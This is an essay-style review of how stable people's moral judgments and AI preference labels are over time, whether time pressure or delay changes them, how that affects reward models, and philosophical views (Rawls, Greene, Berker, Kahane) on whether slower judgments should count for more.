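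On average, 14% of answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. The figure was 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, 10% for the footbridge dilemma and 20% for the one about a switch that would divert poisonous gas. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so these were not mainly people whose answers stayed close to the midpoint. Still, 46% of participants reversed none of their answers to the six dilemmas. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), from an earlier project, found that judgments of sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires about moral values.

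Two other teams studied choices between kidney patients. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, 52 people made at least 300 choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

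People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial ones. These percentages measure how often people gave their usual answer, while the 14% reversal rate for dilemmas measures how often two answers differed. If someone gives her usual answer 87% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will differ more than 13% of the time, because either one could be the exception. Allowing for differences between participants, two answers to the same controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time, compared with 14% for dilemmas.

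*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger version with eight features per patient. The researchers recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The true rates may be higher, because people who return for several sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who don't.

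### A change of mind or a random answer?

A second answer can differ from the first because the person has changed her mind or because she answers somewhat at random. Asking twice can't show which. Suppose 1,000 people judge a dilemma twice and 140 of them change their answer. All 140 may have changed their minds for good. Or perhaps nobody did, and each person gives her usual answer with a probability p of 0.924 each time. The chance that two of her answers differ is then

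2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.924 × 0.076 ≈ 0.14,

so about 140 people would again give two different answers.

A third answer helps to distinguish these explanations. If the 140 people changed their minds for good, they will all keep their new answer. If they were answering at random, about 70 will return to their first one. To change and then change back, a person must give her usual answer, the other one and the usual one again, or the reverse. The probability of this is

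p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p),

which is half the probability of changing between the first two answers, whatever p is.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants to answer a third time. People who had reversed their answer to a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third. The researchers conclude that the changes did not generally last.

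However, an odds ratio doesn't show how many people went back to their first answer. About 12% of all answers reversed between the second and third sessions. An odds ratio of five would fit that total if about a third of the people who had changed their answer earlier reversed it again, and about 9% of everyone else reversed theirs. This is a rough estimate, because the published ratio already adjusts for differences between people and between dilemmas. If it is about right, most changes lasted another week, and fewer people went back than the 50% expected by chance. The results would fit a mixture of lasting changes and random answers.

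People may change their judgments lastingly without a good reason. In the third session, 16% of participants said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it with someone had changed their mind, but they accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test reversed less often, and people who said they enjoyed thinking reversed more often. Both links were weak, and the enjoyment questionnaire was unreliable. There is therefore little evidence that people changed their answers for reasons, although they may not remember or recognise what changed their minds.

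Researchers can also look for lasting change by testing whether sessions further apart in time agree less. If people's answers varied only at random, sessions a week apart would agree as well as sessions two days apart. Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave each feature in each session, then checked how often the weights from two sessions would lead to the same choices. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation of −0.12), so some people's views probably drifted.

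Even a steady drift is hard to interpret. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or grown tired and started taking shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which happened, and that the difference matters to anyone who trains an AI model on such choices. A developer would want the model to follow a considered change of view but not a shortcut taken out of fatigue.

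### Why slow answers are less stable

In both kidney studies, slower answers were somewhat less stable. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, the median response time for controversial pairs was 8 seconds when people departed from their usual answer and 6 seconds when they gave it. People who took longer on average to judge a pair also gave slightly less stable answers to it (r = −0.16, p = 0.05).

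Keswani and colleagues tested whether response time predicted stability, controlling for how difficult each pair was for each person and how many features the person used. They scaled each person's response times from 0 (fastest) to 1 (slowest). The coefficient for mean response time was −0.081 (standard error 0.032). If a person's average time on a pair went from the fastest end of their range to the slowest, their predicted stability on it would be 8 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval about 2 to 14 points). A person's average times usually differ between pairs by much less than the whole range, so the typical effect would be smaller.

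People are slow when their preference is weak, and a weak preference is also easily reversed, so a link between slowness and reversals doesn't show that thinking longer makes people waver. Adjusting for difficulty removes this problem only if the measure of difficulty is good. Keswani and colleagues inferred difficulty from people's choices between other patients, assuming that people add up points for each feature. That method can't capture the difficulty for a participant who hesitates because one patient's drinking reminds her of her brother. Distraction could also produce the link, since someone who stops to answer the door takes longer and may lose her train of thought.

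In the drift-diffusion model, the correlation between response time and stability can be misleading because it can have the opposite sign from the effect of more time. In the earlier examples with no prior leaning, an unhurried person took longer when her preference was weak than when it was moderate, and chose the option she preferred less often (60% of the time against 88%). A researcher who saw only unhurried choices would therefore find that slow answers are less stable, even though more time made the person more likely to choose her preferred option in both cases.

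Real people may not behave like the model, and long thought could make some of them less stable, perhaps by bringing up new considerations each time. Some evidence also links quick answers to instability. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose answers and weights both shifted a lot responded faster than people whose answers shifted but whose weights stayed fairly steady. The researchers suggest the faster group deliberated less. But these groups also chose their own pace, so this comparison has the same weakness.

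Researchers also cannot solve the problem by discarding quick answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, average stability was 93.1% across all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% among those that took at least nine seconds. Keeping only the slow answers would have left a larger share of hard choices, which might cancel out any benefit of careful thought.

### What a randomised delay would add

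None of these three studies controlled how long people took, and Boerstler and colleagues say that causal evidence will require experiments. A researcher could randomly assign people to answer at their own pace or to wait a minute before each answer, then have them judge the same cases under the same timing rule a week later. Random assignment would give both groups a similar mix of hard cases and hesitant people. If the delayed group reversed fewer answers than the other group, by more than chance would explain, the delay would have made their judgments more stable.

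Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 14% of self-paced answers reverse, as in the dilemma study, and a delay lowers this to 10%. If each person judges one case twice, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 2,100 people, by the formula used earlier for cooperation. Fewer people would be enough if each judged several cases, though one person's answers are not independent of each other.

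The researcher would also need to ask why people's answers had become more stable. A longer look at a case might help people remember it and repeat their old answer a week later without reconsidering the case. Changing the names and the order of the details, as these teams did, makes that less likely. A delay could also push nearly everyone towards the same answer, so that fewer people would be close to undecided and fewer would reverse their answers.

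A third session would show whether a delay reduces random answers or discourages people from changing their minds. If the delay reduced randomness, fewer people would change their answer and then change it back. If it only made people more attached to their first view, fewer would make lasting changes.

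## Would slower preference labels differ from quick ones?

Slower labels would probably differ from quick ones if the quick labellers had too little time to read the replies. If everyone had read both replies, an extra pause before choosing would probably change little. These are predictions from laboratory work, because none of the labelling studies below randomly assigned people to work quickly or slowly. The studies show how people label at their own pace, how often they contradict themselves and how inconsistent labels affect a reward model.

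### How labelling differs from laboratory tasks

Choosing between two AI replies often takes minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators took about 419 seconds per choice to read a difficult question about a document and pick the better of two long answers. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers who compared AI-written legal work took a median of about 115 seconds per pair. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared short stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, although they answered six questions about each pair.

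For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people label 1,000 pairs of ordinary chatbot replies. A question and its two replies together averaged 356 words, and people spent about a third of a second on each word of the replies. At that pace, they would read about 30 words before a 10-second deadline.

Under the deadlines from the cooperation experiments, labellers would therefore mostly judge a reply's opening lines. Developers have more reason to worry about a labeller who skims for 40 seconds instead of reading for 90. She has no deadline, but the way she is paid can also encourage her to rush. De Langis and colleagues paid a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so people who worked faster earned more per hour.

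The laboratory findings on reading carry over best to preference labelling, because a labeller who skims can miss a false claim, as hurried readers of headlines did. In the reflection experiments, waits of 10 or 20 seconds did not reliably make people reflect more, and there is little reason to expect such a wait to do more at the end of a labelling task that already takes a minute or longer.

The experiments on cooperation, giving and unfair offers are less relevant, because labellers don't divide money with anyone and are rarely angry with whoever wrote a reply. Moral dilemmas are a closer match, since labellers sometimes judge whether a model should help with a dubious request. But the time allowed had an average effect near zero on answers to dilemmas, and the direction of the effect varied between dilemmas, so those experiments don't predict which reply a hurried labeller would favour.

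### How people read before they choose

De Langis and colleagues blurred all the text on the screen. People revealed it by moving the mouse over it, which recorded what they read and for how long. In 54% of cases, they returned to a section after leaving it for another. They went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last.

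Re-reading was more common among people who agreed about a pair of replies, while going back and forth between the two was more common among people who disagreed. People who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, a difference of about six seconds over two typical replies.

As in the kidney studies, the difficulty of the choice could explain both the reading and the agreement, so these results don't show that re-reading improves labels or that slow reading makes them worse. Someone who finds one reply clearly better may re-read it only as a last check. The statistical tests also treated the labels as independent, although each person labelled ten pairs.

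Skimming did not clearly reduce agreement in this study. People covered 58% of the words when they agreed and 57% when they disagreed. Nobody would reach 100%, because the measure ignored words people passed over in less than 160 milliseconds. However, people chose what to skip, and they skipped more of the reply they rejected, mostly near its end, presumably because they had already seen enough. A time limit would also make them skip text they would otherwise have read. If a reply starts well and ends with dangerous advice, a labeller who runs out of time may prefer it for its opening.

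If slow labels mostly come from close choices, a developer could use a labeller's speed to estimate how strongly she preferred one reply. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried this on MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers with four labels for each pair of replies. They trained a reward model to put a wider gap between the scores of two replies when the labeller had chosen quickly. They compared times only between labels from the same person on texts of similar length.

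Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that the response times were not a useful signal of preference strength in these data. Agreement among the four labellers worked much better, raising the model's score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points compared with training on choices alone.

MultiPref may not have been well suited to this question. Its labellers also rated the strength of their preference, judged several qualities separately and justified their choices, which made the recorded times longer and harder to interpret. Times from a simpler task might be more informative, though people would still spend most of the time reading.

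### How often people repeat their choice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same reply in 51 cases (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called one reply much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%).

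If people gave their usual answer with the same probability p each time, as in the earlier calculation for dilemmas, 68% agreement would imply p = 0.8:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

This estimate is rough because the 68% comes from only 75 comparisons. Its margin of error is about 11 points, which puts p between about 0.69 and 0.88. The returning participants could also answer that the replies were about the same, which the 68% counts as disagreement. If they had been required to choose one reply, they might have matched their earlier answers more often.

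The value of p must also differ between pairs. If people had a fixed preference in 36% of pairs and chose at random in the rest, they would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. Extra time could make the random choices more consistent only if the replies differed in some way the labeller cared about.

Slow labelling doesn't guarantee that people will agree. The seven students in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* took minutes over each pair, yet any two of them preferred the same story only 52% of the time, barely above chance. Their answers don't seem to have been random, because for six of them, overall preferences closely matched their judgments of at least one specific quality, such as how engaging the story was. People who want different things from a story may keep disagreeing however long they take.

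Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labellers recognise their own choices. Fifty people picked the better of two replies and then justified their choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked. They did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One person picked a reply about why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet.

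The original choices weren't necessarily random. The page showed only one reply, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. But the experiment shows that a written justification is weak evidence of earlier thought, because people readily justify a reply they rejected. Anyone who wants justifications to improve labels should ask for them before the choice.

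Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chat system that does something similar. In one version, users watch an agent move around a grid of four orchards and explain in a few sentences whether it behaves respectfully. The system then uses a language model to guess the basis for their judgment, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and to suggest other considerations, such as whether it steals apples. Users can then reassess what they saw.

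In two studies with 30 participants in total, the system captured people's personal definitions of good behaviour more accurately than baseline systems did. It learned from users' explanations as well as their verdicts, so it could have predicted their judgments better even if reflection changed no one's mind. The system's suggestions may also have influenced people. If users see a suggestion that respect includes picking up litter, some will adopt the idea because it sounds reasonable, and a developer would then be training partly on the language model's suggestions.

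### What haste would do to a reward model

The reward-model formula given earlier is the Bradley–Terry model. Rearranged, it sets the difference between two replies' scores equal to the log-odds of the choice, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), where P is the probability that a labeller prefers A. The drift-diffusion model with no prior leaning has the same form, so

r(A) − r(B) = 2va,

where v is the drift and a is the distance to each boundary.

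The difference in scores depends on how strongly labellers prefer A and on how much evidence they gather before choosing. Labellers in a hurry gather less evidence, so the difference shrinks.

Suppose the drift is 0.5 between replies A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.8 between A and C. Labellers with boundaries at ±2 produce score differences of 2.0, 1.2 and 3.2. Hurried labellers with boundaries at ±0.5 produce differences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. These are a quarter as large, but the ranking is still A, then B, then C.

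Even when hurrying doesn't change which reply is preferred, a smaller margin makes the preference harder to detect. Reply A wins 88% of unhurried comparisons with B and 62% of hurried ones, so a developer would need well over ten times as many hurried labels to be equally sure that A is better. In the example, hurrying saves less than three seconds per decision. If reading the replies takes more than a minute, collecting the hurried labels would take much more time overall.

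Smaller score differences also affect training, because they count for less against the penalty developers usually apply when an AI model moves too far from its starting point. A developer could compensate by weakening the penalty if all the differences shrank equally, but not if labellers rushed long replies and took their time over short ones. In that case, a preference between two long replies would look weaker than an equally strong preference between two short ones.

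A prior leaning can cause a more serious problem, because it can change which reply ranks higher. Labellers can see at a glance which reply is longer. Suppose they lean slightly towards the longer one before reading (z = 0.25 or −0.25), and A is the better reply (v = 0.5).

| Reply A is | Prefer A, unhurried | Score difference | Prefer A, hurried | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as B | 88% | 2.00 | 62% | 0.50 |
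| Longer than B | 91% | 2.33 | 83% | 1.62 |
| Shorter than B | 84% | 1.67 | 35% | −0.62 |

In the last row, the reward model gives the worse reply a higher score if the labellers were in a hurry. Collecting more hurried labels would not correct this error, only make the estimate more precise. Length also matters much more overall under time pressure. Whether A is the longer or the shorter reply changes its lead by 2.24, compared with 0.66 without time pressure.

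Some evidence suggests that labellers favour longer documents. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study compared documents that an AI model had written to three standards of quality, and preferred the higher standard 66.9% of the time. But the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues then reversed which document was longer in 300 further pairs and had lawyers judge them. The researchers estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the better documents' advantage over chance.

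The lawyers' preference for longer documents may partly reflect good judgment, since a longer legal analysis often covers more exceptions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they relied on shortcuts such as length, but did not test whether having less time strengthened the preference. Time pressure could even weaken it, if people in a hurry resent having more to read.

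Random labelling mistakes can also make a reward model depend more on length. Wu trained reward models on a standard set of preference labels after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some pairs. Random swaps favour neither long nor short replies, but as the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 50%, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39 (on slightly different measures).

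Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected replies in a small model, and swapping about 33% did so in a larger one. Random labels are wrong half the time, so haste would have to make about a third of the labels random to do the same damage to the small model. A developer might not notice milder damage, because swapping 10% of the labels lowered the model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply by only 0.9 percentage points.

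Wu also reversed the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, which nearly destroyed the signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. A labeller's leanings matter most in close pairs, but haste alone would make those labels random, a much milder change than reversing them all. Labellers would do as much damage as Wu did only if they shared a leaning that favoured the worse reply in most close pairs.

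### What response times could add

In the drift-diffusion model, strong preferences lead to quick choices, so some researchers want to record how long labellers take and use the times to recover information that can't be recovered from the choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a simple rule for doing this. If a choice of A counts as 1, a choice of B counts as −1, and the boundaries are at ±1, the drift equals the average choice divided by the average decision time.

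Decision times help most when nearly everyone agrees. With a drift of 2, 98.2% of choices favour A, and with a drift of 3, 99.8% do. A hundred choices for each pair would rarely be enough to detect that difference. But the average decision times are 0.48 and 0.33 seconds, and a hundred times for each pair would usually be enough to distinguish them. Sawarni and colleagues prove that for simple reward models, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error of their method, which also uses decision times, grows much more slowly. They tested it on simulated choices and times, including simulated judgments of real AI-generated images.

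*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to deal with disagreement among labellers. Suppose 75% of labellers slightly prefer A (drift v = 0.2) and 25% strongly prefer B (v = −1), with boundaries at ±2. About 52% of the labels favour A, yet the average drift is −0.1, which favours B. This can't be seen from the choices alone, but response times help reveal it, because people who prefer B take an average of 1.9 seconds to decide and the others take 3.8.

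Their method weights each choice by its response time. If the model is right, the estimate approaches the average preference as labels accumulate, even if the labellers are anonymous and each judges only one pair. They tested the method on 13,793 real choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its estimates matched the average of people's individual preferences at about 0.998. A standard model that ignored response time already scored about 0.994, which left little room for improvement.

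Response times might also help a reward model adapt to a new person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) studied a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They prove that it cannot always learn a new person's preferences from examples of her choices, even with unlimited examples, but can if it also receives her response times.

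These methods depend on the recorded time being mostly decision time. Sawarni and colleagues subtract the time people need to take in the options. Their main analysis treats this time as known, though they acknowledge that it may depend on the text. If reading two replies takes 90 seconds, give or take 20, a difference of a second or two in decision time will be very hard to detect.

Echenique and colleagues also assume that all labellers have the same boundaries, meaning they are equally careful. A labeller who rushes breaks this assumption. With a weak preference (drift v = 0.2) and boundaries at ±0.5, she decides in about a quarter of a second. Someone with boundaries at ±2 would need a drift of about 8 to decide that fast. Assuming boundaries at ±2 for everyone would therefore make her preference seem about 40 times as strong as it is.

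Kaufmann and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that each labeller tends to choose faster when her preference is stronger. With simulated response times, their method matched the standard one's performance using 61% to 83% as much data. It failed on MultiPref, which suggests that the main obstacle is getting response times that reflect strength of preference.

Developers would also struggle to combine these methods with a rule about time. If everyone had to wait a minute after reading, people with strong and weak preferences would often answer at about the same moment, so their response times would no longer show who found the choice easy.

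### An experiment that could measure the difference

Researchers could test whether slower labels differ from quick ones by randomly assigning labellers to four groups and giving each group the same pairs of replies.

| Group | Time rule |
|---|---|
| Quick | Read and choose within half the usual time for texts of that length |
| Self-paced | No time rule |
| Delayed | Read at any pace, then wait one minute before choosing, with both replies still on the screen |
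| Delayed with justification | The same, but use the minute to write down the best point in favour of each reply |

Comparing the quick group with the self-paced group would show how time pressure affects ordinary labelling. Comparing the delayed group with the self-paced group would show the effect of waiting, and comparing the two delayed groups would show whether writing down reasons matters. Because the quick group would have less time to read as well as to decide, a fifth group could read at any pace and then choose within five seconds. This would show how much of the effect came from reading less.

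The main analysis should be intent-to-treat, so the software would have to accept late answers and the researchers would have to include them. They should also report how many people quit in each group, since hurried labellers may be more likely to quit.

The researchers would need to decide in advance what kind of shift to look for. If the software places the replies at random, about half of the labels will favour the reply on the left, however quickly people choose. A better measure would be how often people choose the longer reply, the more flattering one, or one with a false claim planted in its last paragraph.

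By the formula used earlier for cooperation, a study would need about 390 independent labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 10 percentage points from about 50%. It would need about 9,800 to detect a shift of 2 points. The experiment with short stories collected 140 overall judgments for each pair of AI models, so it could reliably detect a preference for one model only if that preference was at least about 13 points from an even split.

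Labels from the same person are not independent, because someone who likes long replies will tend to choose them repeatedly. If each person labels m pairs and the correlation between any two of her labels is ρ, the required number of labels rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If each person labels 20 pairs and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The researchers would then need about 19,100 labels per group, from roughly 960 people, to detect a 2-point shift. They would also need many different pairs, because labels on the same pair are related.

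The experiment would be expensive but feasible. At 90 seconds per label, four groups of 19,100 labels each would take about 1,900 hours, plus about 640 hours for the one-minute waits. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports paying participants $14 an hour. At that rate, the labelling and waits would cost about $36,000 in total. With documents as long as those in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, the experiment would cost more than three times as much.

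The researchers should measure noise by having people judge some of the pairs again a few days later, under the same time rule but with the two replies in swapped positions. If self-paced labellers choose the same reply both times for 68% of pairs and quick labellers for 60%, about 560 repeated pairs per group would be enough to detect the difference, assuming independent answers. In the simple model with one value of p, that drop in agreement corresponds to score differences about 30% smaller.

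Haste might also push people towards the longer reply in some pairs and the shorter one in others, which would leave the average unchanged. The researchers could check for this with the earlier test for real shifts. They would randomly split the labellers in each group into two halves and see whether haste shifted preferences on the same pairs in the same direction in both halves.

Finally, the researchers could train a separate reward model on each group's labels and have all four models score the same new replies. Wu found that accuracy barely fell when 10% of the labels were wrong, so the researchers should also compare the size of the score differences, how the models rank the replies and how strongly the scores depend on length. If the quick and self-paced models differed only in the size of their score differences, a developer could largely make up for haste by collecting more labels.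 If they ranked the replies differently by more than chance would explain, collecting more quick labels would not remove the difference.

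## If quick and slow judgments differ, which should count?

A slower judgment should count for more when the extra time helped the person judge better, for example by letting her notice a fact she had missed or calm down. Slowness alone is a poor reason to prefer a judgment, because people also use time to talk themselves into what they want. Experiments can help show which of these happened, but not which considerations ought to matter.

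Suppose 60% of quick labels favour a reply that helps with a dubious request, but only 50% of slow labels do. A developer can conclude that time made a difference, but to choose which labels to train on, she also needs a view about what makes one judgment better than another.

### The case for the slower judgment

The usual argument for counting the slower judgment has three premises. With more time, a person takes in more of the relevant considerations. She is also less influenced by passing emotion. And if she later looks back on both judgments, she will stand by the slower one.

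Each premise faces a problem when someone talks herself out of a sound refusal to cheat. Suppose a manager asks a bookkeeper to record a sale in the previous quarter, which would earn them both a bonus. She refuses on the spot but agrees the next morning, after reflecting that the sale is real, that the date would be wrong by only four days, that other departments do the same and that the bonus would pay for her son's school trip.

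She thought of more things overnight, but they support her second judgment only if they are relevant and she gives them the right weight. The school trip is no reason to falsify accounts, and she probably thought of the other departments because she was looking for an excuse.

She is also calmer in the morning, which improves her judgment if what had been bothering her was fear of her manager. But if it was unease about being dishonest, she has lost a useful warning. Similarly, people who reject an unfair offer at once but accept it after a wait may not be judging better the second time, since the offer is no fairer.

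She will probably defend her decision when she looks back next week, with the bonus in her account, but she may be ashamed of it in ten years. The third premise therefore needs to specify when she looks back and under what conditions.

### Rawls's considered judgments

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) uses the term "considered judgments" for those people make with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer.

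Time is not on this list, and choosing slow answers can conflict with it. People who set their own pace tend to be slowest when they find a choice hard, so a developer who kept only their slow labels would keep many of the hesitant judgments that Rawls discards.

Rawls had given a longer list in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The person judging must be safe from the consequences of her verdict and gain nothing by it. She must have looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to put their side. She must feel certain, and competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases at different times. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and preferably be an ordinary case that isn't especially difficult.

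Rawls's last condition is that the judgment be intuitive, meaning that the person doesn't reach it by consciously applying ethical principles. He wants to use these judgments to test principles, and a judgment derived from a principle can't test that principle. An intuitive judgment may follow a long inquiry into the facts, so he distinguishes it from an impulsive one.

Few of the answers in the experiments on time pressure and delay would qualify. The footbridge case is hypothetical, and players in economic games gain or lose money by their decisions. Preference labels come closer, because a labeller usually gains nothing by preferring one reply and can often check the facts. But a labeller who is paid for each pair of replies has a reason to skimp on checking.

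Strictly, both of the bookkeeper's judgments fail, because she had a bonus at stake each time. She would do better to ask what she thinks of another bookkeeper who did the same. Still, the bonus casts more doubt on her second judgment, since it could explain why she agreed but not why she refused. (Fear of being caught could explain the refusal.)

For Rawls, considered judgments are only a starting point. A person then compares them with general principles and revises the judgments or the principles until they agree, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. The most demanding form of this process requires her to consider every plausible principle and the arguments for it, which Rawls doubts anyone can do. This clarifies the third premise, because the judgment that counts is the one she would keep after the whole process. But an enforced delay of a minute, or even a day, allows for only a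 tiny part of it.

### Greene on unfamiliar problems

Joshua Greene, whose psychological model many of the dilemma experiments tested, argues in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014) that automatic responses can get the information they need only from genes, culture or personal experience. If none of these has prepared people for a problem, their automatic responses to it will be right only by luck. He concludes that people should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar.

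Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, illustrates the weakness of learned responses with an experiment on rats. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat until it is full. Under some conditions the rat still presses the lever, because training has attached a positive value to the action, whatever the result. Greene thinks many moral intuitions work similarly. Pushing people usually harms them for no good reason, so people learn to feel that it is wrong, and they still feel this in a story where a push would save five lives.

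Greene's argument supports slow judgment only in some cases. He thinks intuitions give reasonably good advice about everyday conflicts between a person's own interests and her group's, which people have had plenty of practice with. The bookkeeper's temptation is such a conflict, so his argument supports her quick refusal. He also warns that long deliberation can simply combine good intuitions with bad ones, and that every extra step of reasoning is another chance to make a mistake.

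It is also hard to tell which problems are unfamiliar. If "unfamiliar" means that people's experience has not prepared them adequately for a problem, they would have to know how good their responses are before they could call it unfamiliar. Greene suggests treating disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. If two sides accept the same facts and still disagree about what to do, at least one side's intuitions are probably wrong, and both should be wary of their own. But the disagreement may instead come from one side's bad reasoning.

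Dale (2020) argues in *Neurons and normativity* that the idea of unfamiliarity is too problematic to support Greene's conclusion. It is unclear, for example, whether giving preference labels counts as an unfamiliar task. Our ancestors never judged medical advice from an AI model, but people have always had to judge advice.

### Replies from Berker and Kahane

Greene's other argument, as Dale and Gawronski restate it in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, is about what intuitions respond to. Personal force strongly influences people's deontological judgments about trolley cases. Personal force means harming someone with one's own muscles, as in the push, rather than with something like a switch. Greene considers this difference morally irrelevant and concludes that the judgments are somewhat unreliable.

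In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) first rejects some weaker arguments for distrusting emotional judgments. He argues that showing that emotion drives a judgment doesn't discredit it, because many philosophers regard emotion as a way of noticing what matters. Nor can researchers just assume that emotional responses are unreliable shortcuts. They can identify faulty shortcuts in logic or probability because they know the right answers, but in ethics people disagree about the right answers. Sunstein, in *Is Deontology a Heuristic*, finds the evidence consistent with the view that deontological thinking is a shortcut that sometimes goes wrong, but accepts that psychology can't show that deontology is wrong.

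Berker thinks the argument about irrelevant factors is better, but that the brain research contributes nothing to it. It still takes a moral judgment to decide that personal force is irrelevant. Once that is decided, any judgment that depends on personal force can be discounted, whether it came from emotion or calculation. Defenders of deontology can make the same complaint about consequentialist judgments, for example that they ignore the moral importance of the boundaries between one person's life and another's.

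In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he described as a work in progress, Greene replied with an example about juries. Research has found that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions. Concluding that juries in capital cases make some unfair decisions also requires the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant, but it would be absurd to say that the research contributes nothing to that conclusion.

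Greene is right that a finding can matter a great deal when people already agree on the moral premise, and Berker is right that a judgment is discredited because it responds to an irrelevant factor, not because of the mental process behind it. If an experiment showed that hurried labellers prefer longer replies regardless of content, nearly everyone would agree that the hurried labels were worse, but a finding that they more often want a model to refuse dubious requests would leave people disagreeing about which labels were better.

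Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, questions the link between slow thinking and utilitarianism. Most people who accept pushing the man say it is permissible, whereas utilitarianism makes it a duty. Kahane infers that they weigh a duty to save lives against a duty not to harm, and find the duty to save lives stronger in this case. Slow thinking can also lead away from utilitarianism. Immanuel Kant concluded that one must not lie even to prevent a murder, while most people find it obvious that one should lie in that situation.

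If Kahane is right, deliberation still depends on intuition. People who decide that one duty outweighs another are probably using an intuition about how much each matters. Extra time may bring more considerations to mind, as the first premise states, without making people any better at weighing them.

### Intuition as stored experience

Some intuitions draw on more knowledge than a person could put into words. Greene describes an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, who defended moral intuition in 2014. A fictional defence lawyer has strong evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She drops her detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her intuition came from years of experience, although she could not have explained it at the time.

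Greene also cites a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studies skilled judgment. They agreed that trust in an expert's intuition should depend on whether the environment is predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns. An experienced pharmacist may see at a glance that an AI model's advice about a dose is wrong, because she has had her mistakes corrected many times at work. Her quick label could well be better than a layperson's slow one. But a labeller who judges whether replies are too preachy never finds out if she was right.

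Moral judgments seldom get clear feedback. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a study in which the wording of a case still affected moral philosophers' judgments. The philosophers did better than laypeople in some cases, but the researchers say nobody could have predicted which ones without an experiment.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. If a company promotes people who move sales between quarters, its staff may come to feel comfortable doing it. Greene therefore says that good intuitions require both a representative set of cases and feedback that fits the person's values.

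Kahane (2013), in *The armchair and the trolley*, argues that if moral intuitions are reliable, psychological evidence should help to justify moral principles. Presumably, learning which features of a case these intuitions respond to would help show which features matter morally.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral verdicts by intuition and then reason mainly to defend them. He had studied reactions to a story, similar to the one in Paxton and colleagues' experiment, about a brother and sister who have sex. People typically condemned the siblings and stood by that verdict even when they struggled to justify it.

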